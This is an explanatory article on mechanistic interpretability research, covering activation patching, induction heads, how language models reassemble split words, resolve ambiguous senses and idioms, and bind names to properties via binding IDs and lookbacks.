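# Reusable mechanisms for word meaning, comparison and arithmetic inside language models

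## What would count as a reusable mechanism inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software builds an answer by picking one piece, appending it and running the network again. The same network, with a fixed set of stored numbers (its weights), translates, adds, summarises and writes code in this way. Nobody programmed procedures for these tasks. Engineers chose a training method, and training adjusted the weights until the predictions were good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which procedures a trained network carries out by examining its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability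 gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands of how they do it.

A reusable mechanism is an internal computation that a model uses in the same form for two or more different tasks. For example, a model that correctly answers which of two rivers is longer and which of two treaties came first might use one comparison procedure for both questions, or two unrelated procedures, one for lengths and one for dates. The answers alone cannot show which it uses, because they would be the same in either case.

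The difference matters to anyone trying to explain a model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out that, in the most pessimistic case, a model handles every task in its own way, and a researcher with an explanation for each task is no better off than one who has only the model. An explanation of a mechanism that serves fifty tasks would be much more useful. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found what looked like a general way of tracking which property belongs to which name, and called for a search for other "primitive skills" that support general reasoning.

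### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, so layer 20 can still read what layer 3 wrote unless a layer in between cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score,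 called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, each moving information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the operation that determines where information comes from, which uses the queries and keys,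 is separable from the one that determines what arrives, which uses the value and output matrices.

The MLP part transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. It typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

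Many studies work at the coarse level of components, where a component is an attention head or a whole MLP block. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, each with between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Because a model has so many more neurons than components, two tasks can easily use the same components but different neurons inside them.

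### Features and circuits

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is that networks represent more things than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or small subspace in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers of a run) that represents something identifiable, such as "this text is in French" or "the last digit is 7". One popular way to find features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

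A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, a claim that is only as strong as the experiments behind it. The standard example is indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Merullo and colleagues reproduced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. Some attention heads detect that the name "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal that steers later attention away from the repeated name, and mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

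### Switching parts off and swapping activations

To show that a model uses an activation to add two numbers, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the model's answer changes. An activation can correlate with the sum even if the model doesn't use it to add.

Ablation, the bluntest way of doing so, means switching a part off, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They mainly criticize ablation for being indiscriminate. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its answer depends on the prompt being in English, the landmark being the Colosseum and the statement being about a location. Ablating a part that matters for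 any of these will hurt the answer.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt, and the choice of that prompt determines what the experiment tests. Researchers can test where the model handles the landmark by using a prompt that names a different one, such as "The Louvre is in", or where it handles the language by translating the original prompt into Italian.

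Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, except that one part's activation comes from the clean run. A good measure of the outcome is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". With invented round numbers, suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching a single attention head. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is then

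(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

A value of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and 1 that it fully restored the clean answer. The head's activation already carries the effects of every earlier part that fed into it in the clean run. The scores of different parts can therefore easily add up to more than 1, so the 0.75 is not this head's share of the computation.

Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching can also run the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit whose output needs two inputs, A and B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either input is enough, the results are reversed.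 Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's tokens produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping in a related name did. A refinement called path patching changes only what one part passes to one other part, which helps to establish whether the two interact directly.

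All this is slow. Testing 350,000 neurons one at a time takes 350,000 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces them with a fast gradient-based estimate of what activation patching would show for every part at once:

estimated effect ≈ (activation in the source run − activation in the run being changed) × gradient,

where the gradient gives how steeply the output measure changes with that activation. A straight-line estimate goes wrong when the true response is curved. The version that Li and Subramani use averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, which reduces the error without removing it.

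Patching gives a more precise test when the researcher starts with an explicit hypothesis about the procedure. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model computes 3 + 4 + 2 by first forming 3 + 4 = 7, holding that subtotal in a certain activation and then adding 2. The researcher runs a second prompt, 1 + 5 + 8, whose first subtotal is 6, and inserts that activation into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now output 6 + 2 = 8, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. An interchange intervention is another name for an activation patch, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the output changes exactly as the hypothesis predicts. It is a stricter measure than the recovered logit difference, because a patch that only moves the output toward the predicted answer does not count.

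The researcher still has to find the subtotal, which may lie along some combination of thousands of dimensions rather than in a single neuron or head. Distributed alignment search learns which subspace of the activations carries a given variable by training on patching trials. The model's weights stay fixed while the search adjusts a rotation of the activation vector until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates makes the model's outputs match the predictions. The researcher then checks the result on prompts that weren't used in the search. A flexible enough search may find a subspace that can be used to steer the answer even though the model doesn't ordinarily use it, so high accuracy is more convincing when it comes with a control, such as the same search on a model with random weights.

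### The induction head

The simplest known candidate for a reusable mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose the surname Dursley is split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley" and has appeared once in the text. When "Durs" appears again, the induction head finds the first "Durs" and copies "ley" as the prediction for the next token.

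1. At the first "ley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes information about "Durs" into the residual stream there. The position of "ley" now carries a record of its predecessor.
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from those records of predecessors, so the best match is the position of "ley".
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

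*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper, explains that this takes two layers because, before the earlier head has acted, the vectors at "ley" and at the second "Durs" share no information for an attention head to match. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models, which fits this explanation.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it can be detected cleanly. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the model receives a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1.

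Copying a surname and copying a string of random tokens are arguably the same task, so the more interesting claim is that the same heads also do other things. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) picked out heads in a 40-layer model that passed the random-token test, then observed them on other text. When a sentence was given in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. Another worked on made-up lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggest that exact copying may be a special case of a looser rule, which is to find something similar earlier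 in the text and continue by analogy. These are a few hand-picked heads, and the observations don't show that the model would translate worse without them.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all of that improvement. For large models their evidence was correlational, and later work has narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. On 19 tasks presented through a few worked examples, removing function-vector heads harmed performance more than removing induction heads. In models above a billion parameters,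 removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. For predicting tokens late in a text, however, induction heads still mattered more in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in models with less common designs. The term "in-context learning" had therefore covered at least two abilities, and the evidence for the role of induction heads is much stronger for improving predictions as a text gets longer than for learning a task from examples.

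Language models copy by more than one route. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads from concept-level ones, which copy whole words or expressions by meaning. Concept-level heads are used in word-by-word translation. Token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense strings, which can only be reproduced verbatim. The translating head reported in 2022 scored 0.20 on copying random tokens, against 0.89 for a head that specialised in literal repetition, so it may well have been closer to the concept-level kind. If so, there is less reason than there seemed in 2022 to think that one mechanism handles both literal copying and translation, though the evidence for a general copying mechanism within each route is rather strong.

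### Four tests of reuse

Different mechanisms can also produce identical behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some heads in GPT-2 produce induction by another method, with a different intermediate result. In this method, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its *position*, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. A claim of reuse therefore needs evidence from inside the model, and four questions can help assess each candidate.

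**Do the tasks use the same parts?** The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in either. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuit for indirect object identification with one for naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier in the prompt. The circuits shared 25 attention heads, while four appeared only in the first and three only in the second, so the index is 25 / 32, or 0.78. By comparison, two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's parts would score about 0.05. Two circuits can easily beat this baseline if some parts matter for every task, which is why Li and Subramani doubt that overlap shows a common algorithm.

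**Do those parts do the same job?** An attention head that belongs to two circuits might copy in one and suppress in the other. To find out, a researcher has to look at what the head attends to, what it writes and which later parts respond. In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, the mover heads do the same job in both tasks, copying the word they attend to, whether it is a name or a colour. The inhibition heads don't, because although they were also active in the colour task, they spread their signal over all the colour words and slightly hurt the answer.

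**Does an intermediate result taken from one task work when inserted into another?** Activation patching across tasks tests this. If a model uses the same procedure to compare rivers and to compare treaties, then inserting an activation that carries the outcome of the first comparison into the second should change the answer in the predicted way. Feng and Steinhardt ran a test of this kind when they moved the vectors that link names to properties from a task about coloured shapes to one about people and countries, and the model still answered most questions correctly. Such a test is unlikely to succeed by accident, because the later parts of the model have to be able to use the inserted activation. Success shows that the two tasks share a format for the result, but different procedures could produce results in that format, so showing that the earlier steps are also shared requires separate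 evidence.

**Does disabling the mechanism harm the tasks that need it and spare the others?** When Feucht and colleagues removed token-level induction heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. They kept the meaning but lost the exact wording, which is the kind of selective damage one would hope for. Removing enough of any network hurts it, so the experiment needs a comparison with removing an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same type, and tests on tasks that should not suffer. A small effect can also mislead, because a mechanism in constant use may look nearly dispensable if other parts compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda point to backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

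## How does a model work out what a word means?

Assigning meaning can refer to two tasks. In the sentence "The bat belongs to Priya", one task is to recover what "bat" means in English, which could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The model learns this in training and can use it in any text. The other task is to record that this particular bat is Priya's, which is true only in this text. Researchers call the second task binding and mostly study it separately.

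The vector that a model looks up for each token is only a starting point for working out a word's meaning. Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has anything to do with north or east. Even a single-token word such as "bat" has the same starting vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The phrase "kick the bucket" can mean "die", but the starting vectors for "kick", "the" and "bucket" don't contain that meaning.

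### Reassembling words from tokens

A model reads from left to right, so when a word is split into several tokens, the model hasn't seen the whole word until the last one. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) propose in *From Tokens to Words* that the model reassembles the word at that last token in two steps.

1. In the first two or three layers, attention heads move information from the earlier pieces to the last token.
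2. From about the third or fourth layer, MLP blocks respond to the combined pieces by adding a vector for the whole word to the residual stream, until it dominates the last token's vector.

Attention patterns are consistent with the first step. Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the earliest layers of Llama-2-7b, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words attended less to the token before them in early layers and more in later ones.

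Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last token comes to represent a word. They took 10,000 split words and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then tried to tell the two groups apart with a probe, a simple classifier that works from a model's activations. The probe did little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13 of 32. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last token, so familiar runs of tokens can't explain most of the result.

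They also tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closer to the starting vector for the whole word than to any other token's in more than 80% of cases. When typos split the words instead, this happened in about 40% of cases. Words that always take several tokens have no starting vector, so the researchers inserted the vector at the last token into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector produced the original word, so the model does not seem able to reassemble every word.

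Researchers can read a word's identity from its last token. To test whether the model needs the MLP outputs that supply this identity, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then ablated the MLP outputs that resembled the vector for the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify at the last token fell from 85% to 18%, while ablating equally many random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is somewhat circular, because they removed the outputs that resembled the word and then checked whether the last token still resembled it. A test on capital cities is more informative. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Ablating random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and ablating the ones that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model evidently relies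 on those outputs, though they may carry facts about the country as well as its identity.

Later layers can also work from reassembled words in ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b new single tokens for words that it normally splits. They derived each token's vector from the model's reassembled vector for the word and added a small trained correction. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before the change. When the new vectors started from a plain average of the pieces' vectors instead, accuracy was 47.3%.

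### What happens to the pieces

If the last token comes to represent the whole word, it might stop representing the individual pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at each position, and nearby tokens, from the vector at that position. The probes' accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words split into several tokens. Other tokens didn't show this drop. The researchers call it token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that forms whole words.

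They turned the effect into a score for any run of *n* tokens, to find out which runs a model treats as single items:

ψ = (δ(q, 0) + Σ s · δ(t, i)) / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token i places away. The run ends at position q, and the sum covers all its positions for i = −1 and i = −2. The sign s is +1 if the target token is inside the run and −1 if it is outside, so a run that begins in the middle of a word gets a low score. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.582 and ", and fast whole" scored 0.016.

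The score is a poor way to list a model's vocabulary. Applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were split words or named entities, but they included fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names, although some of the others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists".

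Feucht and colleagues did not intervene on the model in this study, so the evidence for erasure comes entirely from probes. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the information may have moved into a form the probe can't detect. There is some reason to suspect this, because Llama-2-7b can still copy English words without the heads that copy whole-word meanings. It presumably copies them one token at a time, which would be hard if the tokens' identities had been erased.

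### Choosing between senses

A language model gives "mouse" the same starting vector in "The cat chased the mouse" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse". Attention heads then add information from the earlier words, about a cat in one sentence and batteries in the other, which makes the two vectors different.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tracked this and many similar pairs through three models ranging from 117 million to 32 billion parameters. On average, the vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and became partly similar again towards the end, but the predictions for the next word differed most in the final layers. Similarity between late vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has separated two senses. *Technical Manual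 for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites work that found word meaning in Llama-2 easiest to read at around layers 6 to 8 of 32. This is close to the depth from which Kaplan and colleagues could best extract reassembled words.

Scott and colleagues also swapped the vectors at the ambiguous word between sentences, and concluded that the late differences determine the output. This causal evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so a model that reads from left to right has the same vector there in both, and swapping it changes nothing. When the cue comes before the ambiguous word, a swap after the last layer must carry over the prediction made at that position, because the model computes the prediction from that vector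 alone.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the heads that carry information from the cue to the noun, using sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one head at "lamb" placed an average of 76% of its attention on the cue. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it had largely been attending to the word just before the noun. Another head in the same layer still attended to the cue. When the cue was a verb, almost entirely different heads attended to it.

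A Pythia model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the cue despite changes in its position and part of speech, which looks much more like a general mechanism. The ablation results support this interpretation less. Rivière and Trott scored each model by how well the distance between a word's vectors in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. The score, a proportion of variance explained, was 0.15 for the small model and 0.52 for the larger one. In the small model, ablating the chosen heads lowered the score more than ablating control heads did, and the extra loss was about a fifth of the model's score. In the larger model the extra loss was about 0.001, and there was none in the layer that predicted the ratings best. Other heads may duplicate the work, or the heads with the most general attention patterns may not contribute much.

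### Idioms

An idiom poses the same problem as a split word, except that its pieces are whole words. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy" in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By layer 4, the vector at "cake" had a similarity of about 0.6 to the vector at "easy". For near-copies of the idiom, such as "a slice of cake", the similarity stayed below about 0.45. Gomes then used path patching to find the connections that produced the difference. Attention between the words of the idiom mattered mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5, nearly always at the last token.

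One attention head had a large effect in six of the eight idioms tested. Each idiom appears to have its own direction in the space of queries and keys, so the head doesn't seem to detect idioms in general. The match between its query at "bucket" and its key at "kicked" scored 72, but only 10 when "missed" replaced "kicked", even though "missed the boat" is also an idiom. These experiments measured similarity inside the network, so they don't establish how much the head affects what the model writes.

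*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the output of Llama-3.2-1B directly, using 245 idioms. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", for example, "old" fits the figurative reading and "angry" fits the literal one. Ablating layer 1 attention at the idiom lowered the total probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. Ablation at the idiom had almost no effect after layer 4.

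The researchers also recorded activations from the early MLP blocks and 20 heads while the model processed the idiom, then inserted them into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". Figurative continuations gained 0.17 on average and literal ones lost 0.29, while patching random components had almost no effect. The results varied widely between idioms, but they are good causal evidence that the early components supply the figurative meaning.

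The model keeps the literal meaning alongside the figurative one. Oh and colleagues found that the position of "because" mainly passes on the figurative reading, while a more direct route from the idiom to the prediction favours the literal one. An earlier sentence can affect which reading the model favours. If the text has just mentioned a vending machine that ate someone's coins, the early layers still retrieve the figurative meaning, but more weakly, and attention in roughly layers 3 to 7 then shifts the result towards the literal one. The early retrieval and the two routes also appeared in three other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

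### Copying a word's meaning

Once a model has a vector for a whole word, attention heads can copy it elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues described heads that do this, called concept-level induction heads, in their dual-route study. They found these heads by looking for ones whose output raises the probability of a word's *second* token before the model has written the first. If "waxwing" consists of "w", "ax" and "wing", a head that promotes "ax" before "w" is written is probably carrying more than the next token. Heads that score high on this measure tend to attend to the end of the word to be copied, where the reassembled meaning should be, rather than to its next token.

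Feucht and colleagues then gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. Ablating the concept-level heads in Llama-2-7b harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Ablating the token-level heads, which the model needs to copy nonsense strings, did not harm the tasks that depend on meaning. It also left the copying of English words intact, because either route can do it. Results were similar in two other models, but the effects of ablating token-level heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The two routes were also less distinct for single-token words.

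The heads' outputs work across languages. The researchers took the output of 80 concept-level heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was processing a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, changed the output language but kept the meaning. The two kinds of head overlap, since in both Llama models the same head ranked highest for both roles.

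### Applying the four tests of reuse

The evidence for reuse is strongest for concept-level heads. Feucht and colleagues ranked heads on a copying task, and the same ranking picked out heads that matter for translation, synonyms and antonyms, so these tasks share parts. Ablating the heads causes selective damage, and a result transferred from one translation task works in another. The transfer experiment did not include synonyms or antonyms, so the claim that the heads do exactly the same job in those tasks rests on the ablations. An antonym task also needs something to turn the copied meaning into its opposite.

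Reassembly passes the transfer test in a different way, because the vector for a split word still works in a prompt about repeating words. But Kaplan and colleagues chose separately for each word which MLP outputs to ablate, and did not test whether different words rely on the same neurons. Similarly, one head recurs across idioms but responds to each along a separate direction. The steps are probably common to many words and phrases, and the stored content specific to each. Whether split words and idioms use the same heads is an open question, because the experiments described here studied them in different models.

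The case for a reusable sense-selection mechanism is the weakest. The heads in the 410-million-parameter model keep their attention pattern across several kinds of sentence, but ablating them does little damage. Rivière and Trott also leave open whether such heads respond to ambiguity. A head that links "marinated" to "lamb" may also link "marinated" to "pork", which has no second sense to rule out. If so, the reusable mechanism would be a more general one that adds information from modifiers to nouns, and choosing a sense would be one of its effects.

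## How does a model keep track of which property belongs to which name?

A language model has to keep track of how the things in a text are connected, as well as what the words mean. Suppose a user tells a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. Answering "Bangkok" requires the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which the model can have learned in training. It also requires linking Bob with Thailand and Alice with France. Those links hold only in this prompt, so the weights can't contain them and the model has to represent them in its activations.

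Researchers call this the binding problem. A list of the people and places mentioned wouldn't solve it, because a prompt with the two countries swapped would produce the same list. Feng and Steinhardt used this example in most of their experiments. Research on binding still starts from their 2023 account, although later work has changed it a good deal.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID.

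1. The model assigns one tag to each pair. The tag depends on the order of the pairs and not on their contents, so the first pair in any prompt gets tag 0 and the second gets tag 1.
2. At "Alice", the residual stream comes to hold both the name and tag 0.
3. At "France", it comes to hold both the country and tag 0. "Bob" and "Thailand" get tag 1 in the same way.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the property that has Bob's tag and retrieves "Thailand".

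The stream can hold a word and a tag at once if the model simply adds two vectors:

representation = content vector + binding vector

The content vector represents the name or country, and the binding vector represents the tag. A name and a country can have different binding vectors for the same tag, as long as the model can match the two vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account in LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model. They call the first factorizability. If the activations at "France" hold only the country and its tag, then replacing them with the activations at the first country of another prompt, such as "Peru", should make the model place Alice in Peru without changing its answer about Bob. The model's answers changed as predicted. When the researchers replaced the activations for both the name and the country in a pair, the model answered correctly about the new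 name and showed no clear preference among the countries when asked about the old one.

The second prediction is position independence, meaning that the model should match tags wherever the names and countries appear in the text. LLaMA models apply position information inside the attention heads, so a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Moving the countries had a small effect because the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of the name in the question. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

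### Exchanging the tags

Researchers can't observe a binding vector on its own because it is always added to some content, but they can estimate the difference between two binding vectors. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over 500 sampled prompts and subtracted the average at the first country. Because the same countries can appear in either place, the content roughly cancels out, leaving the difference between the two binding vectors. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their binding vectors, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand and Bob with France.

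The table gives the share of answers that were still correct according to the original prompt.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above, so the direction of the change matters. The last row is the most convincing because a second exchange restored the correct answers. If the first exchange had merely damaged the representations, the second would presumably have made things worse.

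The model also uses the tags when the question needs more reasoning. In one such task for LLaMA-65B, the prompt gave people's countries, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. To name Elizabeth's favourite colour, the model had to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Exchanging the tags on one side lowered accuracy from 0.73 or more to below 0.3, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to within 0.02 of the original.

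A model can use tags other than the few a prompt produces. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with various mixtures of binding vectors, and most mixtures worked. But when the tags of two pairs were too similar, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. This suggests that the model has a continuous space of tags, in which it can tell two pairs apart only if their tags are far enough from each other.

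### Moving tags between tasks

Feng and Steinhardt's main evidence that the tags are general comes from moving them between tasks. In capital-city prompts with three pairs, they removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added differences estimated on the same task or on others. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the capital-city task itself, 0.87 with those from prompts that list all the names before all the countries, 0.80 with those from a task about people's favourite foods, and 0.71 with those from the coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31, where chance is 0.33.

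Tags from a task about biographies gave only 0.47. Each property in that task is a description about a sentence long, so its tag can't be measured at a single token. The low figure may therefore be due more to the measurement method than to the model.

A multiple-choice task provided a clearer exception. The prompt first assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative", then presented a film review for the model to classify. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a model further trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, "C" stood for "Negative" and "A" for "Positive"; in the other, the letters were swapped. "Negative" came first in both prompts, so on the binding-ID account its position should hold the same word and the same tag in each. Copying activations from one prompt to the other at the end of each option should therefore change nothing. But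 copying the activations at the final piece of each option and the blank space after it made the model use the other prompt's letters almost every time, so those activations must have contained the letters. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, because the model stores one member of the pair with the other and doesn't need a shared tag. Since the model and the task both changed, the experiment doesn't show which caused the different result.

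### Looking back for the answer

The tag experiments don't show how the model gets from the question to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and describes a pattern it calls a lookback. The model copies a piece of identifying information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that content. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer, matches it to a key formed from the address, and brings the content forward. This suits a model that reads from left to right, because it processes the content before it sees the question and so has to store information in a form it can retrieve later.

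The test stories have two characters who each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and we ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains. The model would answer as follows.

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
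2. At "coffee", the residual stream collects the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, which serve as the address, next to the ordering ID of the coffee.
3. At the last token of the question, the stream receives copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. These are the pointer for a first lookback, which retrieves the ordering ID "second drink".
4. That ID becomes the pointer for another lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee".

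To check the last step, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last token from that story into the original one. If the vector contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying the vector anywhere between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". So the model must hold a pointer first and fetch the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56. These experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so they don't show what goes wrong when it fails.

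A similar process handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model creates an identifier for the sentence and later, between layers 24 and 31, uses it to look back for information about the character Bob can see. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves, though their first results suggest that it is Carla's ordering ID.

A result from a different kind of model fits the idea that a model re-reads a property when the property is needed. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a test with two objects, each of which had one colour in reality and another in a painting. Probes at one object's token could read the other object's colours almost as well as that object's own, and the small advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The token evidently didn't keep its object's colours well separated from the other's through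 the text.

Ordering IDs are compatible with position independence because the model writes "second" into the vector for Bob when it first reads the name. Changing the vector's apparent position afterwards doesn't alter that information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that reliance on this kind of content-independent order information is a common finding in research on binding.

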